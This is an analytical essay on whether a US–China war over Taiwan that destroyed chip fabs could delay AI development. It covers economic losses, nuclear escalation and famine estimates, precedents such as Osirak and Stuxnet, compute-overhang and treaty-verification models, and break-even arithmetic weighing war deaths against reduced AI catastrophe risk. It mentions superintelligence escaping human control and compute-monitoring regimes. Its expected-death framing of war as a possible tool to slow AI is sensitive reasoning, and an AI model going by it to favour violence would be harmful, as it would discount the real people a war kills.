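Bloomberg's economists model three kinds of damage: a shortage of chips, a collapse in trade and a panic in financial markets. They assume that a factory's output falls by the same percentage as its chip supply, since a car with one chip missing can't leave the factory. In a war, China would stop exporting its own chips too. Outside China, production of advanced electronics would then fall by 75%, and that of other goods that use chips, such as cars, by 65%. In China, output in these industries would fall by about 30%.

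They assume that the United States and China stop trading entirely, that China and America's allies impose 50% tariffs on each other, and that fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. They model the market panic on the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

These losses overlap. A Korean factory that can't get chips has nothing to export, so closing its port does no further harm. To avoid counting the same loss twice, Bloomberg keeps only the larger of the chip and trade shocks for each industry. The $10.6 trillion therefore doesn't divide neatly into chip losses and trade losses.

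Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year. If a third of that is in China, a rough estimate from Bloomberg's assumptions is that the chip shortage alone would cost these industries $3.2–3.6 trillion in a war, about a third of the war's total cost. The true share could be higher, because carmakers without chips would also stop buying steel. It could be lower if the loss of trade would have done as much damage to some industries anyway. In a blockade, the same industries would lose $1.8–3.6 trillion of a total of about $5.9 trillion. Bloomberg attributes most of the blockade's cost to chips.

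Even a war that left Taiwan's chip factories running would be an economic disaster, because the United States and China would stop trading and ships would avoid the region. A blockade would do less damage if Taiwan could still export its chips.

The chip losses would also last longer. Ships can return to a port soon after a ceasefire, but replacing Taiwan's fabs would take at least four years. If the direct loss from the chip shortage starts at $3.4 trillion a year and shrinks by a fifth of that amount each year as new fabs open, it would add nearly $7 trillion over the four years after the first year of the war. Bloomberg's figure doesn't include any of these later losses.

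Companies and governments would find ways around some of the shortage. Carmakers could redesign their electronics for chips still available, and governments could reserve the scarcest ones for medical equipment and power grids. But Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that switching chips is much harder than switching oil suppliers. A manufacturer that changes chips has to alter its software and have the product certified again.

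Bloomberg's first-year figure could be too high or too low. The model assumes the war lasts a year, though Bloomberg's analysts think a few months is plausible. It leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, and it may understate how far stock markets would fall if investors suddenly had to stop counting on AI. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world output. The model also assumes neither country attacks the other's homeland, so it doesn't cover a war in which they bomb each other's fabs and data centers.

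### How a war could turn nuclear

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran another 15 games to see when commanders might use nuclear weapons. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) found that the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing and the defeat threatened Communist Party rule, because a Chinese team could then be tempted to use a nuclear weapon to rescue the campaign. The 2023 games suggest that the invasion would probably fail if the United States intervened, so a successful American defense would also be the outcome most likely to make China consider nuclear weapons.

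Fang (2024) reports that at least one side used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 war games and that casualties could reach the hundreds of millions. The games didn't measure how likely nuclear use was, according to the Taipei Times, so the result doesn't mean that a real war would have a 53% chance of turning nuclear.

A larger American arsenal might not make China more careful. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports that the Chinese teams did not consider American nuclear superiority in their calculations about deterrence. Cancian found that diplomacy was far more effective than nuclear threats at stopping a losing Chinese team from using nuclear weapons.

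Other exercises are better evidence of how a nuclear war might unfold than of how likely it is. In two games by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, the organizers decided in advance that China would launch limited nuclear strikes on American forces (CNAS (2024)). The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* describes a similar exercise, in which the nuclear phase began three weeks into a war in 2030. The participants concluded that the two countries could avoid a full-scale nuclear exchange, though the limited nuclear war might drag on without a winner. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one exercise and no government has ever tried to fight a limited nuclear war.

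In an earlier pair of CNAS exercises, the players chose whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither Chinese team used them early, but one fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland (CNAS 2023). This matters for a war over AI because destroying China's fabs and data centers would mean attacking the mainland, which a blockade of Taiwan would not require.

Forecasters have estimated the overall danger of nuclear war, but not the danger from a war over Taiwan specifically. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, gave 1%. If the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2045 is 25%, and such a war accounts for a fifth of the total danger, then the chance that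 the war would become a nuclear catastrophe on that scale is 4% based on the experts' estimate and 0.8% based on the superforecasters'. If it accounted for all of the danger, the chances would be 20% and 4%.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the deaths in the worst estimates come from hunger. When nuclear weapons set cities on fire, the smoke can carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain doesn't wash it out. The soot then blocks some sunlight for years, and harvests fail around the world.

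Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. In their largest case, the United States and Russia use 4,400 weapons, which kill 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion others starve within two years. In a smaller case, 500 weapons kill 164 million people directly and famine kills about 2.5 billion. They assume that countries stop trading food, which makes the famine much worse in places that depend on imports.

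Critics doubt that so much soot would rise so high. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled an area with too little to burn. How much soot would reach that height depends on how much fuel a modern city contains and whether its fires merge into a firestorm, and no one can test either at full scale.

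Other researchers accept that the climate would cool but expect fewer people to starve. Governments could give people the grain that now feeds livestock, and farmers could switch to crops that tolerate cold. This would take a lot of cooperation from countries that had just been through a nuclear war.

The 5-billion-death case also doesn't fit a war between the United States and China very well. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700, of which some 1,770 are deployed. If both countries used every warhead they could launch quickly, the total would be only about half the number in that case. Many American warheads would probably hit missile silos in China's western deserts, where there is little to burn.

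But many Chinese warheads are several times as powerful as the 100-kiloton weapons that Xia and colleagues assume, and China's coastal cities are large and dense, so the 500-weapon case is a closer but still rough match. A war that drew in Russia could come much closer to the largest case.

### An example of expected deaths

Expected deaths are the average toll over many imaginary repetitions of the same war. If *C* is the number of deaths from conventional fighting, *p* the chance of a large nuclear exchange and *N* the number of deaths it would cause, the expected total is

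*C* + *p* × *N*.

Take 500,000 conventional deaths, a 5% chance of a large nuclear exchange, and 5 billion deaths if it happens. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The first is far above the toll in the CSIS games, to allow for a long war and for the deaths they leave out. The expected total is

500,000 + 0.05 × 5 billion = 250.5 million.

The nuclear case accounts for 99.8% of this total, so raising the conventional toll tenfold, to 5 million, would increase it by less than 2%. The next table keeps the conventional toll at 500,000 and changes the other two numbers.

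| Kind of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected total at a 5% chance | Expected total at a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of weapons, with worldwide famine | 5 billion | 250.5 million | 25.5 million |
| Hundreds of weapons, with severe famine | 2.5 billion | 125.5 million | 13 million |
| Attacks on cities, with little famine | 100 million | 5.5 million | 1 million |
| A few weapons against military bases | 1 million | 550,000 | 505,000 |

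If the worst case is a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, a 0.5% chance of it still makes the expected death toll about 50 times the conventional toll. Expected nuclear deaths exceed conventional deaths once that chance is above 1 in 10,000. Conventional deaths make up most of the expected total only if any nuclear war would be very small, or if the chance of a large one is tiny.

This calculation uses the chance of a large nuclear exchange, which is lower than the chance of any nuclear use. If a war had a 25% chance of any nuclear use, and a fifth of those cases escalated to a large exchange, the chance of a large exchange would be 5%. It could be far lower if leaders were as good at stopping escalation as the Heritage participants expected.

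The average of 250 million deaths also doesn't describe any of the likely outcomes. At a 5% chance of nuclear escalation, 19 out of 20 such wars would kill about 500,000 people and the other one would kill 5 billion. Anyone who compares the cost of a war with the benefits of delaying AI has to decide how much weight to give the war that kills 5 billion. With a death toll that high, each additional percentage point of risk adds 50 million expected deaths, so the choice between blockading Taiwan and bombing targets on the Chinese or American mainland could affect expected deaths more than all the conventional fighting.

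## Whether the delay would last

After a war, AI progress might return to its old pace a few years behind schedule, or it might be faster or slower than before for decades. Destroying buildings and machines would mostly cause a one-time delay. A lasting change of pace would have to come from something else, such as the loss of engineers, a larger government effort or a treaty.

Suppose that AI is *d* years late when chip production has recovered, and that it then advances at *s* times its peacetime speed. An ability that needed another *x* years of peacetime progress now needs *x*/*s* years, so it arrives

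*d* + *x*/*s* − *x*

years late. The table starts from a delay of four years.

| Speed of progress after the recovery | Delay to an ability that needed 5 more years | Delay to an ability that needed 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before the war | 4 years | 4 years |
| 20% slower | 5.25 years | 6.5 years |
| 25% faster | 3 years | 2 years |

For the first few years after a war, a one-time delay, a lasting slowdown and a change of direction would look alike because everyone would be short of chips. Growth rates after the fabs reopened would distinguish the first two. If the stock of compute again grew about 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improved as quickly as before, the war would only have delayed AI. If growth stayed slower for years after the shortage ended, the slowdown would be a lasting one. A change of direction would be harder to see in these figures. If a treaty banned large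 general-purpose models, for example, chip production might recover completely while companies used the chips for drug research and older chatbots.

### What strikes did to nuclear programs

Nobody has bombed a country's AI industry to slow it down, but governments have attacked nuclear programs for that reason. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt it and still had no nuclear weapon ten years later.

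The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the strike made Iraq more determined. Before the strike, the Iraqi program lacked direction, and Iraq had made no firm decision to build a weapon. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors had a good chance of noticing any attempt. After the attack, Saddam Hussein backed a secret program to enrich uranium, which foreign intelligence agencies mostly missed. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists dispute much of what Hamza has said, so these numbers may be too high. But inspectors found a very large program after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb.

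There is no agreed figure for the delay. The strike closed off the plutonium route, and Iraq might have started a secret program eventually anyway. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike could even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq's program ended because it lost a war in 1991 and had to let United Nations inspectors dismantle the program. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had not restarted the program.

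Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. It probably broke about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that the sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to the journalist David Sanger. In 2013, Ivanka Barzashka compared that estimate with inspectors' data and judged the effect to be much smaller. Iran replaced the machines within months, and its production of enriched uranium kept rising. Nobody can observe whether it would have risen faster without the worm.

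In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The first American intelligence report estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear program*. The Pentagon soon said one to two years. According to later intelligence estimates reported by the Miami Herald, Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year afterward. That last estimate hadn't changed by May 2026, despite two months of a new war, according to Slattery, Landay and Banco.

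These figures are the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. In June 2025, the earliest date for a bomb was therefore between September and December 2025. By May 2026, it was between February and May 2027. The date had moved by about 17 months, but the damage accounts for only about six of them. The other 11 months passed between the two estimates without Iran coming any closer, as far as American analysts could tell. Iran may have feared more bombing, or it may have made progress that nobody saw.

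Bombing has made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing began. The International Atomic Energy Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

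Iran also kept much of what it would need to start again. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may have enough enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert, thinks the strikes caused a significant delay but left Iran able to rebuild (Cohen, *The threat from Isfahan*, 2026). American intelligence analysts didn't expect more strikes to soften Iran's position in negotiations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

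Leading-edge fabs are far harder to replace than centrifuges, and too big to hide, so destroying them would cause a longer delay than any of these attacks. But the political response could be similar. A government that had left AI mostly to private companies might decide after an attack to start its own secret program. Data centers and research teams are much easier to hide than fabs, particularly if better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need.

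### How quickly industry has recovered

Bombing did little lasting harm to German industry in the Second World War. In 1943, American bombers attacked the factories in Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which nearly every machine needed. The official US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers drew on stocks, redesigned their products to use fewer bearings, and bought some from Sweden. The government also moved aircraft production into smaller plants that were harder to find, and output rose from about 25,000 planes in 1943 to almost 40,000 in 1944.

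AI companies would have fewer ways around the loss of leading-edge chips. A fab depends on one huge clean room, so nobody could divide it among dozens of workshops, and no neutral country has a spare supply of Nvidia processors.

Recovery after the war was fast too. By about 1950, West German industry was producing as much as it had in 1936, and Japan's economy was back to its prewar size by the mid-1950s. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most bombed Japanese cities had returned to their prewar size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. American aid and trade with the United States helped both countries recover, and West Germany still had more industrial equipment in 1945 than in 1936 because so much had survived under the rubble.

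Losing people did more lasting damage than losing buildings. Fabian Waldinger, another economist, compared how German and Austrian university departments fared after losing scientists to Nazi dismissals and after losing buildings to bombs. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its research output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The effect of the bombing had disappeared by the 1960s, but the effect of the dismissals lasted until about 1980. If chipmaking is similar, the death or scattering of TSMC's engineers could slow the industry long after new fabs had replaced the old ones.

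Some of those scientists did excellent work in Britain and the United States, so the world lost less than Germany did. If Taiwan's engineers also escaped, AI development worldwide would recover sooner than Taiwan's chip industry.

### Whether a war could speed AI up

Governments at war have also pushed some technologies ahead much faster than peacetime companies would have. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built it, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In early 1942, treating a single patient with penicillin used about half the American supply. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, drug companies had made more than two million doses. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, who study innovation, found that American regions with more wartime research contracts were still producing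 more patents decades after the war.

War can set back civilian technology while advancing military technology. The BBC shut down its television service in September 1939 and didn't reopen it until June 1946. In a war over AI, governments could take scarce chips from consumer services and give them to military projects. The public might see AI stagnate for years while secret systems improved.

A crash program would have less room to speed up AI than the Manhattan Project had with the bomb. That project cost about $2 billion in total, or 1% of American output in 1945. AI companies already spend a larger share than that every year, so the government could not multiply their budgets. During a chip shortage, extra money would mostly raise the price of the remaining chips. The government could help more by giving one project a large share of those chips and making competing companies pool their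 research.

The larger acceleration might come after the war. Much of the world now depends on Taiwan for leading-edge chips because that is cheaper than making them at home. After a shortage, governments might each pay for their own fabs, packaging plants and memory plants. Together they could end up with more capacity than the industry would have built in peacetime, though at greater expense. During the shortage, researchers would also think of methods they couldn't test on a large scale, and they could try them as soon as enough chips became available.

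Other consequences of war would hold AI back. A poorer world would have less to invest, and governments would first have to repair power grids, ports and homes. The disruption to trade could outlast the physical damage. World trade didn't regain its 1913 share of output until about the 1970s, after two world wars and a depression. If the United States and China each had to make every part of a chip without the other's suppliers, both might build worse chips at a higher cost for decades.

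The public might also turn against AI, especially if people blamed it for the war. But revulsion has restrained the use of weapons more than research. Horror at poison gas in the First World War led to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned using such weapons in war but not making them. In 1936 a German chemist discovered tabun, the first nerve agent.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is the computing power that accumulates while something holds AI development back. Once the restraint ends, developers can use all of it at once, so AI makes up part of the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple model of this.

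Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, as in the earlier calculation with *p* = 1/2, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Research also speeds up as AI improves. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, which is the square root of compute, doubles every year. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Gan took that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

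Let research capacity be 1 at the start. Over 18 months, a developer does as much research as it could do in

(2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 = 2.64 years

at its starting capacity. Now suppose it stops for a year while its compute keeps growing. It resumes with a capacity of 2 and needs only 11.2 months to do the same research. It finishes after 23.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the final result by only 5.2 months. The first new ability after the pause is still a full year late, but the delay shrinks with each later one.

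Gan doesn't consider a war, but the same model shows why it matters what a war stops. The table assumes that no existing chips are lost and that growth in compute returns to its old rate afterward.

| What stops | Final delay if it stops for one year | Final delay if it stops for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Research, while compute keeps growing | 5 months | 3.6 years |
| Growth in compute, while research continues | 7 months | 1.1 years |
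| Both | 1 year | 5 years |

Cyberattacks that ruined training runs would belong in the first row, because the fabs would keep working and companies would keep installing chips. After five years of this, research that would once have taken 18 months would take one month. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of such a sudden jump after an international pause.

Destroying the fabs would prevent an overhang, because no new chips would pile up. After the fabs recovered, AI would advance no faster than it would have with the same compute before the war. But as the second row shows, a developer already this close could still finish within three years on the chips it had.

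In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever happens to AI research. But investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could train better models, which would make the overhang smaller. Demand for existing AI services would still give them a reason to buy chips.

### Whether an agreement could preserve the delay

A treaty could turn a temporary shortage of chips into a much longer pause in AI development. Wars have led to strict limits on technology, but mainly for the losers. After the Second World War, the Allies banned aircraft production in Japan until 1952 and in West Germany until 1955, and both countries fell far behind in jet aviation. Jet technology kept advancing in the United States and the Soviet Union, partly because both recruited German engineers. The victors had much less success in restraining each other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would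 have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its first bomb in 1949.

After a war between the United States and China, neither country would probably be able to impose inspections on the other, as the victors did on Iraq in 1991, so both would have to agree to them. Barnett and Scher think that governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI work on demand, and that a halt might have to last for decades while researchers learned how to make advanced AI safe. A chip shortage of four to ten years would be too short for that research, but it could give governments time to negotiate.

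In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how such a halt might work. Countries would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and track every new chip. They would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model while staying under the compute limit. Barnett argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to do this. Unlike a government's refusal of inspections, the discovery of a better algorithm can't be reversed. It may also be impossible to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

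A war that destroyed chips and fabs would undo some of this loss of control, because inspectors would have fewer chips to find and only a few leading-edge fabs to watch. Rebuilding could erase that advantage. Barnett regards the concentration of the supply chain as helpful for control, and if every large country built its own fabs after the war, inspectors would have many more to watch. Wartime chaos could also make it easier to hide existing chips.

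Better algorithms would survive the war, and the faster they kept improving, the sooner a limit on compute would stop being useful. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train, threefold annual improvement in algorithms would cut that to about 400 after five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. Tenfold annual improvement would cut it to one. But if algorithmic progress depends on experiments as much as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithms would improve only about eightfold during a five-year halt in chipmaking, and the model would still need more than 12,000 chips. A limit on training might therefore last longest in a war that stopped chipmaking, as long as AI couldn't yet do most of the research itself.

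An agreement to extend the delay would be hardest to reach politically just when it was most feasible technically. Barnett warns that a direct war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and could increase the pressure to build advanced AI for military use. Narrowly avoiding a war may make an agreement more likely than fighting one would. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

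Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they would need to know that they could catch a cheater in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together, with one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. But both countries' compute keeps growing during a joint pause, so the follower would catch up in 8.6 months if it began cheating after one year, and in 5.7 months if it began after two.

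In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. Getting caught in time leads to an open race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of that is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

As the time to catch up gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to reach 32%. Inspections eventually cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's numbers, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. The values are invented, so these dates matter less than the fact that growth in compute weakens the agreement.

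If a war cut off both countries' access to new chips, the time needed to catch up would stop getting shorter. An agreement could then last until the fabs reopened, and perhaps longer if it limited how many chips they could make. But the war might also leave the two countries with more equal compute. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, which is too short for an agreement if inspections are as burdensome as originally assumed. Hostility after a war could make inspections more burdensome too, since military officials would resist letting a recent enemy into their data centers.

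Barnett's and Gan's arguments both suggest that governments would have to agree early, before new fabs opened and algorithms improved much further. If a ceasefire left AI for later negotiations, governments would lose the years when limits on compute were easiest to enforce. They could make this less likely by working out inspection methods in peacetime, when engineers from both sides could still test them together.

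### If industry needed decades to recover

A large nuclear war could delay AI for much longer. It might destroy both the fabs and the factories that make chipmaking machines, and kill many of the people who know how to run them. If world output fell by 75%, regaining the old level would take 35 years at 4% annual growth. At 8%, roughly West Germany's rate in the 1950s, it would take 18 years, but West Germany had rich trading partners that had escaped most of the damage.

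Some countries might escape the worst of a nuclear winter. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, examined which islands could best keep feeding their people, and found Australia, New Zealand and Iceland among the most promising. None of them makes leading-edge chips, so they would have to preserve what they could and start by making much simpler chips. The chip industry took about 50 years to get from the first microprocessor in 1971 to Nvidia's H100 in 2022. Survivors with textbooks and old machines to study could avoid many of the mistakes made along the way. But they would still need enough customers to pay for each new generation of factories, and a small, poor population might not buy enough chips to justify a modern one.

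Researchers who have studied worse disasters mostly expect humanity to recover. In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez concluded that extinction would be unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 50%, 90% or even 99.99% of people. Survivors would be spread across many places and could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm. The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but worried that people have already burned much of the coal that is easiest to reach. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding technology after a collapse, suggests charcoal and hydropower as partial substitutes.

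No past event is a close test of these arguments. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people without causing a lasting loss of technology, but medieval villages depended far less on distant suppliers than a chip factory does. A society could recover its farms, steel mills and railways and still be decades away from making an AI processor.

After that point, AI might return faster than it first arrived, because people could use any model that survived without repeating the years of research and the large training runs that produced it. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a large collection of open-source code in an Arctic mine, on film designed to last 1,000 years. Copies of AI models would be easier to lose, because ordinary hard drives often fail within ten years and someone would have to keep copying the files onto new ones.

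## Whether the delay could be worth the cost

Some AI researchers fear that superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. If a war gave people more time to prevent that, the delay could in principle save more lives than the war took. The comparison fits in one line:

net lives saved = Δ*P* × *L* − *W* − *B*.

Δ*P* is the probability of an AI catastrophe without the war minus the probability with it. *L* is the number of people a catastrophe would kill. *W* is the expected number of war deaths, including any from nuclear weapons. *B* is the number of people who would die because medical advances from AI came late. The formula counts only deaths, so it leaves out the wounded, the trillions of dollars in lost output and any effect of the war on people's freedom.

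The fall in risk can't be larger than the risk itself, and estimates of that risk vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Gan takes a figure of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. These are personal judgments, and nobody can measure the true number.

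### How much safer AI would have to become

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, and late medicine cost no lives, the war would break even when Δ*P* equaled *W*/*L*. For a conventional war that killed 500,000 people, that is

500,000 / 8.3 billion = 0.00006, or 0.006 percentage points.

If there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, the expected toll rises to about 250 million. To be worth it, the delay would then have to lower the danger from AI by more than 3 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 7%. If the chance of nuclear war were only 0.5%, a fall of 0.3 points would be enough.

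Nobody can estimate the danger from AI to within a percentage point, let alone a few thousandths of one. The first threshold is so low that the case for a war sure to stay conventional depends almost entirely on whether the delay would make AI safer or more dangerous.

### People who would die waiting

Delaying medical advances from AI could cause far more deaths than the conventional fighting. Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a four-year delay would lead to almost 250 million deaths. The table adds these deaths to the break-even figures.

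| Expected war deaths | AI would have prevented no deaths | It would have prevented 10% of deaths | It would have prevented nearly all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.006 points | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| 250 million | 3 points | 3.3 points | 6 points |

The figures in the last two columns are slightly too high, because they count cures that AI wouldn't provide if it caused a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the expected loss from delayed medicine would be about a tenth smaller. Doctors might also find some of the same treatments using the AI they already have.

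Bostrom thinks people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette have the wrong picture. A better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing it is also dangerous, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else within decades. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

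(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. These are some of the waiting times that give people now alive the longest expected lives:

| Danger if launched now | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
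|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. A long delay achieves little if safety research is very slow, and is unnecessary if it is very fast, because a short delay is enough.

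These waits are probably too short. The model spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, so that 2.5% of people die each year. But about 62 million people die each year, which is only about 0.75% of those now alive, because most of them are young. If the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises as they age, the 8-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years. Fewer existing people would therefore die during a delay of a few years than the model implies, though still a great many.

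The model also assumes that nobody has to die to obtain the delay. An expected war toll of 250 million deaths, spread over four years, would double the world's death rate. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during a pause, the best pause generally gets shorter.

Old and seriously ill people have the most to lose from waiting, while young people have more time to wait for safer AI. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch. A war would serve both groups badly, since it would send young people to fight and make old people wait longer for treatment.

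In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Under many assumptions, Bostrom does favor moving quickly toward AGI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. But he warns against drawing policy directly from his models, and he deliberately leaves people who haven't been born yet out of the analysis.

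### Counting future generations

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss in the same sense as a death. If it is, that loss can outweigh everything else in the formula.

Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. *L* is then about 100 trillion, and a fall in AI risk of only 0.00025 percentage points would offset an expected war toll of 250 million. Delaying medical advances by four years hardly changes the result. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

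But a nuclear war could also end humanity's future. If such a war has a 5% chance of happening and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to extinction, it adds 0.005 percentage points to the risk of extinction. That is 20 times the fall in extinction risk needed to make up for the deaths alone. Someone who counts future generations should therefore worry more about whether the survivors could recover than about how many people a war kills.

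Even this view doesn't imply waiting until AI is perfectly safe. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, because waiting exposes people to other disasters. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The leaders of a country losing a war might be such actors.

### Whether delay would make AI safer

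Extra years reduce the danger only if safety researchers learn how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend (*alignment*) or governments build institutions that could stop a dangerous project. In his models, Bostrom assumes that before AGI exists, safety research reduces the danger by 5% or 10% a year. The table shows what four extra years would achieve at those rates and at a slower one.

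| Yearly fall in the danger | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Falls to 9.6%, by 0.4 points | Falls to 48%, by 2 points |
| 5% | Falls to 8.1%, by 1.9 points | Falls to 40.7%, by 9.3 points |
| 10% | Falls to 6.6%, by 3.4 points | Falls to 32.8%, by 17.2 points |

If the danger starts at 10%, only the fastest of these rates justifies an expected 250 million war deaths, and then only if few people die because medical advances arrive later. The case for delay looks much stronger if the danger starts at 50%.

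The table assumes that safety research continues at its normal pace during the war, which is unlikely because safety researchers also need chips to test models and examine how they work. If a chip shortage halved their pace for four years, they would gain only two years' worth of extra research. If it slowed their work as much as it slowed the rest of AI development, they would know no more when superintelligence arrived than they would have without a war.

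Some safety work, such as mathematical theory and close study of small models, needs few chips. Governments could also reserve chips for safety work. But a government that had just lost most of its chip supply would have many other uses for the chips it had left, especially weapons.

Gan describes another way that delay can backfire. Training a stronger model adds some risk, and keeping a model in use adds more each month. Slowing development doesn't reduce the risk from training, and it increases the risk from use because models are in use for longer. Under these assumptions, a delay without any safety research makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the shortage forces companies to shut the models down.

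The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have an AGI, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing about it. A war over Taiwan in the next few years would probably come before that. It would lengthen the period of guesswork and might leave governments too impatient to pause later, when a pause would do the most good.

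War also changes who builds AI and how. Bostrom lists many ways a badly planned pause could do harm: work could go underground or move to less careful developers, military projects could escape the rules, and a recession could make countries more hostile to each other. He is writing about deliberate pauses, but a war could cause all of these harms at once. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would encourage both countries to cut corners on safety and could push them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

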